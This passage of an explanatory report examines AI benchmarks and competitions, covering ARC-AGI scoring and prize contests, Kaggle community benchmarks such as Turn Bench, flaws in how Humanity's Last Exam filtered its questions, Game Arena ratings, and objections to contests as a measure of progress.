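A score on the first two benchmarks is essentially the percentage of puzzles solved. An ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on how many actions the player needed. Each move or click counts as an action, but thinking doesn't. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people did.

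In the April 2026 revision of *ARC-AGI-3*, the score for a level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of actions the AI system used. If the baseline is 10, a system that needs 20 actions earns 25%, and one that needs 100 earns 1%. Without the square, they would earn 50% and 10%. The foundation squares the ratio to penalise systems that win by trying everything.

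The cap of 1.15 limits the reward for outperforming people. Without it, a system that found a two-action shortcut through a 20-action level could gain enough credit to distort its score for the whole game. The paper gives the maximum score for a level as 115%, but its formula squares the cap, which allows 132%.

Later levels count for more, because the early ones are easy and a system may pass them by luck. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on up to 5. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level. A system needs 10 actions on each of the first two levels, 20 on the third and 40 on the fourth, and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

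$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.0625 + 5 \times 0}{15} \approx 27\%$$

even though it completed four of the five levels. A second cap prevents a game's score from exceeding the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/15 or 67% here. A system therefore can't make up for an unfinished level by being very quick on the others. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

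A system can finish the games and still score low on this scale. If it completed every level of every game but used three times as many actions as the baseline, it would score 11%. People also lose points for extra actions. About half of those who complete a level need more actions than the baseline, which helps explain why OpenAI estimated the average human tester's score on the public games at only 48%.

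To save money, the foundation stops an official run once the system has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It considers the effect negligible, since a system that finished at that point would earn only 4% for the level. But players have to complete the levels in order, so a system stopped on the second level also loses its chance at the last three, which carry 80% of the weight in a five-level game. The system that needs 100 actions where people need 10 would get nothing in an official run, because the run would end after 50.

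### From program search to training during the test

The first contest ran on Kaggle in 2020, with $20,000 in prizes and 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute force. It had a library of simple hand-written grid operations and tried combinations of them until one turned every example input into the correct output. It then applied that combination to the test grid.

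This method works only when the right combination is short. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 possible two-step sequences and 100 million four-step sequences. Entrants still relied mainly on program search for the next three years, including in the two ARCathon contests, which the organisation Lab42 ran in 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes.

Chollet and Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize in June 2024 with more than $1 million in prizes. It attracted 1,430 teams, and the winning team, the ARChitects, scored 53.5%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) instead names MindsAI as the winner, with 55.5%. The ARC Prize requires winners to publish their code, which may explain the discrepancy.

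Not all of the improvement since 2020 can be credited to the prize. ARC Prize's *Blog* announced a record of 39% on June 21, ten days after the launch, so much of the work behind that score was probably done before the prize began. The remaining rise, to 53.5%, took about five months.

The winning method was *test-time training*, which briefly adjusts a model's parameters for each puzzle using that puzzle's own examples. Normally the parameters stay fixed during a test. Each puzzle has only a few examples, so teams create more by rotating the grids or swapping colours. Making the same change to every example pair produces another consistent puzzle to practise on. Chollet and colleagues see test-time training as another way of searching for a program, because the adjusted parameters act as a program for solving that puzzle.

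### The 2025 contest

The 2025 contest used ARC-AGI-2 and attracted 1,455 teams, almost the same number as the year before. NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won with 24.0%. The ARChitects came second with 16.5%, and MindsAI third with 12.6%. NVARC built on the ARChitects' winning program from 2024 and improved it with a large amount of synthetic training data. Its model had 4 billion parameters.

The winning program cost about $0.20 per puzzle to run. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists the contest's computing budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about $0.42 each. The hidden set was small enough for luck to affect scores. A score of 24% on 120 puzzles means the program solved about 29, with a 95% Wilson interval of 17% to 33%.

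The grand prize, which eWeek reports as $700,000, required a score of 85%, and nobody reached that score in 2024 or 2025. The five highest-scoring teams in 2025 shared $50,000.

The contest also gives prizes for papers, and it received 90 submissions in 2025, up from 47 the year before. The first prize, another $50,000, went to Jolicoeur-Martineau for a paper on a model with only 7 million parameters. The model starts with a rough answer and revises it up to 16 times. It solved 45% of the puzzles on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

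Liao and Gu came third with an even smaller system. It starts each puzzle with an untrained network of 76,000 parameters and spends about 20 minutes searching for the shortest description of that puzzle. It solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 test set without using data from any other puzzle. The 2020 winner had a similar score on a different set, but it relied on operations written by hand.

Both papers support the designers' claim that the puzzles need little outside knowledge, since neither system had learned any language or facts about the world. They also show that a system can get a moderate score on ARC-AGI-1 without being able to do anything else.

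### The 2026 contest

The 2026 contest offers $2 million in prizes across three tracks, for ARC-AGI-3, ARC-AGI-2 and papers. ARC Prize requires teams to publish their solutions before they receive official scores on the private tasks. This is the last year for ARC-AGI-2, and the foundation has promised to pay that track's grand prize to the best team.

Some entrants have combined old and new methods. Case and Danger wrote a program-search system with no neural network. It solved 13.3% of the public test puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 for $0.000035 each, less than 1/5,000 of NVARC's cost. When they combined it with NVARC's published program, they reached 31.5% on the Kaggle leaderboard, compared with NVARC's winning score of 24.0%. Leaderboard scores aren't final, but the result suggests that the two methods solve partly different puzzles.

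In the summer of 2025, the foundation ran a 30-day preview contest for ARC-AGI-3 with three public and three hidden games. Tufa Labs, an AI research lab, won with 12.6%. Its program used a four-layer neural network to predict which actions would change the screen. The runner-up's program, which scored 6.7%, mapped which screens led to which others. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, both programs tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination by chance.

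Tufa Labs also came first at the first milestone of the 2026 contest, on June 30, for which the foundation had set aside $37,500. According to ARC Prize, the lab's new entry, The Duck, uses Qwen 3.6, a small open language model with 27 billion parameters. The model writes and runs Python code to examine the game, takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. It can view the board as a picture or as rows of symbols, or zoom in on one region. When the record of the game gets too long, the program deletes the oldest messages, a practice that OpenAI partly blamed for GPT-5.6 Sol's low official score.

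The second and third entrants both showed Google's open model Gemma-4-31B pictures of the board and asked it what to do next. The third entrant had also written software to generate several possible actions and choose between them, but switched it off for the best run. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools made its model play worse, and attributed its progress to better base models and pictures. These are the teams' own accounts of a few entries, but they suggest that elaborate harnesses help less on hidden games than on games their builders have studied.

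The third entrant also found that results on the public games did not predict leaderboard scores well, as expected if the hidden games really do differ from the public ones. The announcement gives no scores for the three entries, so it doesn't show how close they came to frontier models.

The second milestone was due to close on September 30, and the final results were due on December 4, 2026. No results from either stage had been found at the time of writing.

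### Contest winners and frontier models

In December 2024, the contest winner was briefly almost level with the best system built on commercial models. Those systems competed on the foundation's secondary leaderboard, which allowed internet access and more computing power. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports a top score there of 53.6%, by Jeremy Berman on December 18, compared with the ARChitects' 53.5% in the contest. Two days later, the foundation published o3's scores of 75.7%, at a cost of up to $100 per puzzle, and 87.5%, with far more computing power.

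ARC-AGI-2 sharply reduced frontier models' scores. The post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that the public version of o3 scored 3.0% at medium effort in April 2025. The public version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December 2024, and at high effort it mostly timed out or didn't respond, so the fall from 75.7% overstates how much harder the new puzzles were for the same system.

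By the end of 2025, frontier models had overtaken the contest winner on ARC-AGI-2 as well, though at a higher cost:

| System | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | March 2025 | 0.3% | $0.08 | $27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | March 2025 | 1.3% | $0.004 | $0.31 |
| NVARC (contest winner) | November 2025 | 24.0% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 31% | $0.81 | $2.61 |
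| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | Late 2025 | 54% | $31 | $57 |

The last column shows the cost per puzzle divided by the score. NVARC cost about a third as much per solved puzzle as Gemini 3 Pro alone, and about a seventieth as much as Gemini with a harness from the company Poetiq. Gemini 2.0 Flash was even cheaper, but it solved only one or two puzzles out of 120.

The comparison isn't exact, because the foundation scores contest entries on the fully private puzzles and commercial models on the semi-private ones. It also leaves out training costs. NVARC's program only solves ARC-AGI puzzles, whereas Gemini can also write letters and fix code. The contest is therefore better evidence of how cheaply a specialised system can solve these puzzles than of how close open models are to frontier models in general.

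Frontier models scored near zero on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched in March 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. Claude Opus 5 later reached 30.2%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. Tufa Labs' 12.6% in the preview contest was well above all four launch scores, but it came from three early games, so it doesn't show that a simple search program would have beaten those models on the finished benchmark.

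### What each version revealed

Language models grew enormously between 2019 and 2024, but this barely raised their scores on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even the newest base models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 if they answered without reasoning first. Scores rose when systems began to adapt to each puzzle during the test. Contest entrants did this by adjusting a model's parameters, while OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering.

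The foundation claims that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time that precisely identified the arrival of this kind of reasoning. That is too strong, because o3 also made a large jump on FrontierMath. But outsiders had good reason to put more weight on the ARC-AGI-1 result, because the foundation kept the answers to its hidden puzzles private, whereas OpenAI had access to most of FrontierMath's answers.

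Systems did much better on ARC-AGI-2 when they repeatedly checked and corrected their own work, which Chollet and colleagues call a *refinement loop*. The puzzles suit this method because a system can test a proposed rule on the examples before using it. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman describes a loop that set a new ARC-AGI-2 record when the best language models scored only 16%. His system writes many candidate rules in plain English, checks how well they reproduce the examples, and uses the results to write better ones.

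Poetiq's harness, which also uses a refinement loop, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% but made each puzzle 38 times as expensive. Developers can also build such loops into the model itself. The extra computation isn't always necessary. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

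A refinement loop needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. ARC-AGI puzzles provide one through their examples, and programming tasks through automatic tests, but much ordinary work has no such check. Chollet and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that AI systems could reliably automate a type of task if it came with a check and their training data covered it well.

ARC-AGI-3 removes the examples, so a system has to test its ideas about a game by acting. ARC Prize reports that Astra, at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected that even an AI system able to win the games would need many more actions than people. Astra also invented a compact notation for its notes on where objects were and which moves to make next.

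The foundation now says frontier models' results are closer to all or nothing, because once a model infers how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. If that is right, counting actions adds less information about these models than the designers had hoped, although it still penalises programs that search blindly.

Each version has also lasted for less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019, and o3 reached 87.5% on it about five years later. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, when leading models scored close to zero. Around the end of that year, Poetiq claimed 75% with GPT-5.2, above the human average of 60%. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* notes that Poetiq's figure did not come from the official semi-private test. On ARC-AGI-3, the best official score rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in a little over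 five months.

The benchmarks' growing fame partly explains this acceleration. Four leading AI companies published ARC-AGI scores in 2025, so they had a reason to work on this type of task that hardly anyone had in 2019. But practice on the older puzzles can't easily explain the results on ARC-AGI-3, whose hidden games are a different kind of task and were designed to differ from the public games.

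### Plans for ARC-AGI-4

The foundation was preparing a fourth version before Astra's result. OnPage News' *Arc Prize Foundation Hiring Platform Engineer to Lead ARC-AGI-4 Benchmark* (2026) reported in April, less than a month after ARC-AGI-3 came out, that the foundation was looking for someone to lead the work. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports that the foundation plans a new version every year up to ARC-AGI-5. If models saturate each version in about five months, as they did with ARC-AGI-3, every released version would be saturated for more than half of each year.

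Case and Danger described ARC-AGI-4's topic as open-ended innovation, but noted that the foundation had not yet released official material about it. In its report on Astra, the foundation said it was studying how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. It acknowledged that every ARC-AGI-3 game has fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most real-world situations.

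A benchmark for innovation would need a different scoring method. An ARC-AGI puzzle has one correct grid, and an ARC-AGI-3 game has a final level, so a computer can score both without human judgment. If the task is to create something new and useful, there may be no correct answer to compare it with, and the foundation would need another way to score thousands of attempts consistently.

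## Competitions to write the tests

In most of the contests described so far, the organisers supplied the tasks and the public tried to solve them. In others, members of the public write the tasks, AI models attempt them, and the people who wrote the best tests win prizes.

Kang and Aaron (2026), two members of Kaggle's staff, estimate in their talk *Agentic Evaluations at Scale* that more than ten new AI benchmarks appear every day. Many soon go out of date, because their makers move on to another project and stop testing new models. Benchmarks also tend to cover what AI researchers know about. Kang described an exception that an AI laboratory was unlikely to have written. An engineer in Turkey who had worked with wastewater plants for 20 years knew of fatal accidents at plants where staff had ignored safety procedures. He drew on this experience to write a benchmark to find out whether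 AI could help prevent such accidents.

Writing good tasks takes expert time, and nobody has found a way to avoid this. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists as an open problem how to design tests of general ability that need little or no human input and don't saturate at the human level. For now, a contest is a cheap way to get expert hours, since most entrants aren't paid.

### The DeepMind and Kaggle contest

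In March 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle invited the public to write tests for five of the ten abilities in DeepMind's framework: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. According to Google's announcement, the top two entries in each track would receive $10,000 each and the four best entries overall would receive $25,000 each, for a total of $200,000. Entries opened on March 17 and closed on April 16, with results due on June 1.

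Entrants built their tests on Kaggle's Community Benchmarks, a service that lets anyone write a task and run it on a range of frontier models. For each task, the author writes a prompt and one or more checks on the reply. In Kang and Aaron's example, the prompt asks what gets wetter as it dries, and a line of code checks that the reply contains the word "towel". If a simple rule can't check the reply, another AI model can judge it. Several tasks make up a benchmark. The service makes it much easier to write a test, but not to write a good one. For example, the towel check would also pass a reply that said the answer was not a towel.

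Kang said that judging innovation and creativity still requires human experts, and that getting them to agree takes effort. Neither Google's announcement nor the winners' own accounts give the judging criteria or the number of entries, so it is hard to tell how selective the prizes were. The judging drew at least one complaint. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* repeats a claim from the forum Hacker News that an AI wrote one of the four overall winners, but it doesn't name the entry or give any evidence. Even if the claim is true, a benchmark written by an AI could be sound, and the judges' main task was to determine whether each test measured what its makers said it did.

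### Turn Bench

Turn Bench won a prize in the executive functions track. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon, one of Turn Bench's two makers, describes two sets of simple games whose conditions change partway through.

In the first set, the Farm Games, the player spends each turn either gathering resources or building a farm, which takes several turns but then produces resources by itself. In an example with invented numbers, the player needs 100 gold in 20 days, gathering brings in 4 gold a day, and a farm takes 6 days to build and then yields 10 a day. Gathering alone would bring in only 80 gold, so the player should build the farm. After three days, the goal changes to 12 gold by day 6. The farm would now be ready too late, and the player can win only by abandoning it and gathering for the last three days.

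Some models chose badly at the start. Others noticed the change but stuck to the old plan. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, but then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

The second set, the Battle Games, resembles Pokémon. Each side has three creatures, and the player has to learn by trial and error which types are strong against which. In some variants, the strengths reverse partway through. Qwen3-30B, a small open model, found an ideal match-up on its third turn but spent about ten more turns rechecking the bad ones. Soon after it committed to the ideal match-up, the strengths reversed, and it didn't look for a new one.

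This design makes recall much less useful. A model may have read thousands of pages about Pokémon, but the table of strengths is hidden and can change during play. The moves are simple, so a model shouldn't fail just because the game is complicated. But anyone can play the games online, so developers could train later models on them, and the mid-game change would no longer be a surprise.

There are 8 variants with 100 scenarios each, and a game can last more than 20 turns. To save money, the software ends a game as soon as the player can no longer win. In the Farm Games, it also awards a win as soon as the model switches to the right strategy. zxsimon found that models that switched almost always went on to win, so awarding the win early probably changes few results. However, the score then measures the decision to switch more than the ability to carry out a plan.

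All five people who tried the Battle Games found them trivial. That is encouraging, but five people are far short of the representative sample DeepMind asks for in its framework. Even if all five had won every game, the result would be weak evidence about people in general. If only 55% of people could win every game, five randomly chosen testers would still all do so about 5% of the time (0.55⁵).

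zxsimon's account of the prize is unusually frank about the test's limits. It describes how models failed, and gives no table of scores. It also concedes that Turn Bench neither closely resembles real work nor shows that results hold up when the prompts change, and that one of these is needed before anyone can treat a score as evidence of wider ability.

### Confidence and schedules

One of the four overall prizes went to GAUGE, a test of metacognition. Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026) describes a three-stage test with questions on mathematics, logic and facts. It measures how accurately a model judges its own confidence, whether the model changes its behaviour when unsure, and whether that behaviour is connected to its confidence. A model that reports being 40% sure but answers when it could have declined does badly on the last part. The researchers tested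 eight models from four families, but the company's announcement gives no scores and mentions no human testing.

zxsimon, who also entered the metacognition track, explains how a bet can reveal confidence without asking for it. Suppose a model gains *a* points for a right answer, loses *b* for a wrong one, and gets nothing if it declines to answer. If it wants as many points as possible on average, it should answer only when its chance *p* of being right satisfies

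$$p\,a > (1-p)\,b, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. A tester can vary these stakes to find the point at which the model starts declining to answer. Recalling more facts can raise the number of right answers, but it isn't enough on its own to determine when a model should decline. Inferring confidence this way assumes that the model tries to maximize its expected score, and a more cautious model would look less confident than it is.

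Another entry in the executive functions track shows how to produce fresh questions almost without limit. Lothian, in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, asks models to draw up staff rotas. A program generates each problem, and a standard piece of optimisation software computes the best possible rota, so no expert has to write an answer key. Models score from 0 to 100 according to how close they come. The problems range from 105 to 3,360 slots to fill:

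| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 | 63.1 |

The first three models perform almost equally on small rotas but clearly differ on large ones. Claude Opus 4.6 came last of these four on small and medium rotas but second on large ones, so its overall rank depends on how much weight the large rotas get.

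Lothian doesn't mention testing people, and few people could fill 3,360 slots well by hand. A human planner would use software, and a model with the right tools could too. The benchmark therefore cheaply and precisely measures unaided planning on one kind of problem, which is narrower than executive function.

### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Humanity's Last Exam also began as a contest to write tests. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Søren Riis and Marc Roth are joint winners of Humanity's Last Exam*, more than 1,000 researchers and other experts submitted over 70,000 questions on more than 100 subjects. Five of the best models of late 2024 attempted each question, and a question went forward only if all five failed. Experts then reviewed and refined the remaining questions, and a panel of experts and organisers chose the final 2,500, fewer than 4% of those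 submitted. The people who wrote the best 50 questions won prizes, and every contributor could become a co-author of the paper.

In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. It had used an AI agent to search the literature and had experts check a sample of the results. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson, a synthetic element of which physicists have made only a few atoms. FutureHouse objected that chemists expect oganesson to be a solid. It partly blamed the review rules, which didn't require reviewers to verify an explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

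The exam's makers partly confirmed the finding. They organised another review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, and they promised to keep revising the exam. The two percentages don't contradict each other, because they come from different sets of questions and different standards of error. Even the lower percentage would matter a good deal to a reader comparing two models whose scores are a few points apart.

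### What the filter lets through

A high error rate is what anyone should expect from a filter of this kind. If the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that answers correctly gets no credit, so the question looks hard and survives. Suppose a share *f* of the submitted questions have wrong answers and all of those survive, while only a share *q* of the sound questions defeat every model. Among the survivors, the share with wrong answers is

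$$\frac{f}{f + (1-f)\,q}$$

If 5% of 1,000 submitted questions are faulty and one sound question in five defeats all the models, 50 faulty and 190 sound questions remain, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%. If reviewers then caught half of the faulty questions and rejected no sound ones, the faulty share would still be about 12%.

The problem gets worse as models improve. If the models get only one in 20 sound questions wrong, 51% of the questions that survive the filter are faulty. The formula overestimates this percentage a little, because a wrong official answer may be a popular misconception that the models share, in which case the filter removes the question. But the formula also leaves out ambiguous questions and questions with obscure trick answers, which tend to survive too.

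The filter is also unfair to the models used for filtering. Suppose two models each answer half of all questions correctly but make unrelated mistakes, and the organisers keep only the questions that the first model got wrong. The first model will score close to zero if it gives the same answers again, while the second will score about 50%. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the gap is usually smaller.

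A better check is to have a second expert answer each surviving question without seeing the official answer. This takes much longer than reading an explanation and finding it plausible, and very few people may be able to do it for the hardest questions.

### Questions anyone can check

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of easy questions that models still sometimes get wrong. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes 544 prompts in 136 groups of four related questions. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The organisers keep 432 of the prompts private and have published the other 112.

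The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, which would normally mean that the benchmark was close to saturation. The main score is stricter because a model passes a group only if it answers all four variants correctly across repeated attempts. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.6%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Misreading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and most of these errors involved position, direction or counting objects.

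Rojas adds that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy could fail most tasks that have many steps. That is right if there are enough steps and any single error makes the task fail. At 97% accuracy per step, with independent errors, the chance of getting every step right falls below half at 23 steps.

The benchmark came with a contest for everyday questions that current models get wrong, with a deadline of December 15 and $50,000 worth of Kaggle merchandise as prizes. Submissions go through the same kind of filter as those for Humanity's Last Exam, so faulty questions will again be over-represented. But anyone who can see the sign can check the colour of a letter in a few seconds, whereas checking a chemistry answer may take a specialist an afternoon. So easy questions are much safer to collect from the public, though they test reliability and leave out most of what people mean by general ability.

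### Letting the opponents set the difficulty

Kaggle's Game Arena has models play each other, so it needs no questions, and the difficulty rises as the opponents improve. It opened in 2025 with chess. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) announced the addition of poker and Werewolf, a party game in which some players hide their identity and the others try to expose them. In chess both players see the whole board, but the new games were meant to test how models handle hidden information, risk and other players' intentions.

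According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, every model plays many matches against every other, and anyone can inspect the game software and harnesses. Kaggle also publishes the models' conversations and replays of the games. This openness is useful because Google owns both Kaggle and some of the competing models. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that two of Google's models held the top places in every ranking. This result isn't evidence of bias, and outsiders can use the published material to check for any.

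Kang and Aaron describe the ratings as similar to Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use. In the standard version, the same formula that Chatbot Arena uses for its votes gives player A an expected score *E* before each game. After the game, A's new rating is

$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

where *R* is A's old rating, *S* is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how far one game can move a rating. Suppose model A has a rating of 1,600, model B has 1,500, and *K* is 20. A's expected score is 0.64. If A wins, it gains 20 × 0.36, or about 7 points, and B loses the same number. If A loses, it drops about 13 points, because the result was more surprising.

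Reliable ratings take a very large number of games when luck plays a large part. Aaron said that the poker comparison needed about 400,000 hands. If, for example, the result of a hand has a standard deviation of 10 big blinds (the larger of poker's two forced bets), a player who wins 0.05 big blinds a hand on average would need 160,000 hands before the lead reached two standard errors (2 × 10 / √160,000 = 0.05). Models also take several turns in each hand, and Kaggle has to pay for every turn.

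The poker games also show how much a result can depend on playing style. Aaron observed that Grok often bets everything it has, and that some newer models play worse than older ones because they avoid risk. A single rating can't fully represent such differences. If reckless players beat cautious ones, cautious players beat patient ones, and patient players beat reckless ones, giving each type one rating can't predict the winner of every matchup.

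A rating alone also can't show how far a model is from human ability, because only the differences between ratings matter, as on Epoch's Capabilities Index. Suppose the top model in a chess pool has a rating of 1,700 and a good club player beats it in 10 of every 11 games. The expected-score formula puts her 400 points above it, at 2,100. If every model were replaced with a much stronger one, and the chances between each pair stayed the same, the models' ratings could be identical even though the club player would now lose 10 of every 11 games against the top model.

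Measuring the distance between models and people requires either adding people to the pool or having the models play opponents whose strength against people is already known. Chess has many such opponents, since programs and people have played each other for decades. For a newly invented game, the organisers would have to recruit and pay human players. If a player won or lost every game, the results would show only which side was stronger, because the rating formula gives no finite gap for a perfect record.

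Comparisons over time need a similar link. If this year's models play some of last year's, the ratings can show how much stronger the new ones are at that game. Aaron pointed out that companies withdraw old models, and that the name of an online service doesn't always show which model it runs. Once the old models are gone, nobody can rerun the matches that connect one year's ratings to the next.

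## Objections to competitions as a measure of progress

Even a fair contest can be a poor guide to how capable AI has become, because the strongest systems may be missing or the winning methods may be useless outside it. Some critics object to who runs the contests, or to the effect prizes may have on AI itself. Secret tasks also make results less reproducible.

### The strongest models can't enter

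Entries to the 2026 ARC Prize run without internet access, which ARC Prize says excludes models such as GPT and Claude. Computing budgets are also restrictive. Each entry had about $50 in 2025, which would have paid for about a seventh of one game in GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3. The contests therefore mainly measure small open models and reveal very little about the frontier. At the end of 2025, a commercial model with an outside harness scored more than twice as high on ARC-AGI-2 as the contest winner.

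Sculley and colleagues answer a related complaint, that a fixed deadline may keep out good entries. They report that whenever they combined several teams' entries, the result was little or no better than the best entries alone. If the teams had found different parts of the solution, combining their entries should have helped. They conclude that Kaggle contests extract nearly all the signal available within the contests' constraints.

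That argument covers only methods that somebody entered, and it doesn't seem to hold for ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger added their program search to NVARC's winning program and scored well above the original, though possibly on different puzzles.

A better reply is that organisers can test the excluded models separately. ARC Prize does this on its verified leaderboard, the source of Astra's scores, so the public does get an outsider's figure for frontier models. But the leaderboard lacks some of a contest's protections. ARC Prize tests models on different dates and sends the tasks to the companies' servers, and a harness can put one company's models at a disadvantage, as OpenAI complained in July 2026. Sculley and colleagues suggest a standard under which companies that sell access to models would agree not to collect or train on data that may appear in evaluations. This would help if the companies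 kept to it, but outsiders would find that hard to check.

The other reply is that cheap systems are worth measuring. ARC Prize plots each system's score against its cost per task because it regards efficiency as part of intelligence. Even people who reject that view can use the contest results to see what anyone with a modest computer can now do. That affects how widely an ability will spread, but it is weak evidence of how good the best systems are. The objection therefore holds for contests on their own, but is much weaker when the same organisation also tests frontier models.

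### A prize attracts specialised methods

In Sculley and colleagues' experience, teams exploit anything that gives them an advantage on a leaderboard, sometimes without knowing it. Organisers can fix an accidental leak once they know about it. Legitimate specialisation is harder to deal with, because a team that wants to win has little reason to build a system that can do anything beyond the competition's task. NVARC's program, for example, solves only ARC-AGI puzzles.

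Chollet's criticism of chess programs also applies to competitions, because an entry's skill may come from what its team knew about the puzzles. Some of the rise in winning scores on ARC-AGI-1 between 2020 and 2024 came from people's better understanding of the benchmark.

Defenders of contests reply that the test tasks are hidden. Teams can still practise on similar puzzles, so hiding the tasks works better when they differ substantially from the public ones, as they do in ARC-AGI-3. Tufa Labs did better in that contest without hand-made tools. This is only one team's account, but it suggests that organisers can design tasks that make specialisation less useful.

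Defenders also point out that ARC Prize entrants have to publish their code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Outsiders can therefore check how much of a winning program is specific to the puzzles, or try it on something else. This makes specialisation visible but doesn't prevent it. Organisers could go further by running each winning program on a different kind of puzzle, changing only its input format, and publishing both scores.

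The claim that contest techniques later spread to general systems is the hardest to assess. Chollet and colleagues found refinement loops both in contest entries and in systems built on commercial models, but this doesn't show which group had the idea first. Step-by-step reasoning, probably the most important recent technique, began as a way of prompting language models and didn't come from a contest. The evidence that techniques spread from one year's contest to the next is much clearer. NVARC, for example, built on the ARChitects' program. Companies rarely disclose how they train their models, so outsiders may never be able to trace a technique from a prize-winning entry to a commercial product.

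### Short tasks with checkable answers

Sculley and colleagues' definition of a competition requires an objective scoring rule. They also observe that the easiest reasoning tests to design use problems that are hard to solve but whose answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. Much valuable work can't be checked so easily. A researcher, for example, has to decide which question is worth asking, and may wait years to find out whether she chose well.

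The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, expects this difference to matter. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he predicts that Astra will have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and will do best where someone can verify the answer. He wrote this on launch day and called it very tentative.

In the 2026 study *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both cases. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar. The agents would presumably have scored well on an automatic check that the code ran, even though the experts found the research inadequate.

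Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, since agents that satisfied the judges half the time would still fail twice in a row 25% of the time. The judges had worked on the same questions, so they may have preferred their own approach. Both models are also older than Astra.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied software development on a larger scale. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Measuring coding alone would have greatly overstated the increase in finished software.

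The gap doesn't necessarily mean that the extra code was bad. Suppose coding takes up a share *s* of the work behind each release, AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast (a rise of 180%), and everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases then grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/2.8}$$

This equals 1.3 when *s* is about 0.36. If coding was a little over a third of the work, the other tasks, such as planning and testing, could explain the whole gap between coding and releases. The gap would still support the objection, because a generally capable system should be able to speed up those other tasks too. Another possible explanation for the lack of extra downloads is that people did not want more software.

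In reply, Sculley and colleagues argue that contest hosts have a strong incentive to choose a scoring rule that reflects real use. Their best example is OpenVaccine, whose winning programs also worked outside the contest. But they don't claim to have shown a general link between contest results and real-world performance, which they list as a subject for future research.

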